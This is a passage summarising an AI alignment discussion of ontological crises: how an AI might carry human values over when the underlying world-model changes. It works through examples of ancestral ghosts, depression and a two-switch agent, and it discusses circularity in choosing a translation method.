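Demski doubts that this is always what the person would want. Suppose you and nearly everyone you know try to keep the ghosts of your ancestors happy, and you explain honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives in terms of what the ghosts would like. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. Demski describes three ways you might react:

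- You drop the explanations but keep the values, and still think that lying is wrong.
- You drop every value you had explained by ghosts. You still enjoy beauty and dancing, but no longer care much about truth or family.
- You keep some of these values and drop others, perhaps by asking which ones you would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

If your beliefs already include how you would respond to such news, there is no crisis, because an AI can follow that response if it understands you. The hard case is when you can predict your reaction but don't trust it. You would want to think it over, or to know what you would conclude if you were wiser. De Blanc proposes studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Demski thinks describing what people do in these cases wouldn't be enough, because they may not endorse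 it.

Demski therefore thinks that Wentworth's picture of translating between two models is close but not quite right. There may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. It is also unclear why the person should want a translation at all. For example, people might want to end depression but be unable to grasp that it is really a cluster of problems that reinforce one another, while an AI understands the cluster and has no single concept of depression. The AI should neither try to convince people that depression is cured nor fall back on their cruder model.

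The person can ask that the AI's estimates track the truth about depression better than the person's own do, judged by the person's beliefs about what good tracking would be. We already trust experts in this way, as when we rely on a brilliant psychiatrist's diagnosis over our own without understanding the theory behind it. On this view, the person's standards might even favour giving up the concept of depression.

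If the right method of translation depends on what the agent wants, choosing the method may also be circular, depending on which of its preferences the agent uses to choose. Suppose the agent with two switches adopts whichever translation it would approve of afterwards. With the reward for the first switch, it would keep that switch on more often than it would have under any of the other three rewards, so it would approve of its choice. It would likewise approve of each of the other three candidates after adopting it, so the rule accepts all four, just as the reward condition did.

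The agent can avoid the circularity by using a preference it already has, stated in terms that apply to any pair of models. "Change as few verdicts as possible", "drop what has no counterpart" and "ask a person before acting on a doubtful match" all make sense before the agent knows its new reward. These preferences can conflict, as the first two do over the ghosts, and the agent then needs another preference to choose between them. This regress ends once the agent reaches a preference definite enough to apply. If it never does, someone else has to decide, and only the third preference provides for that.
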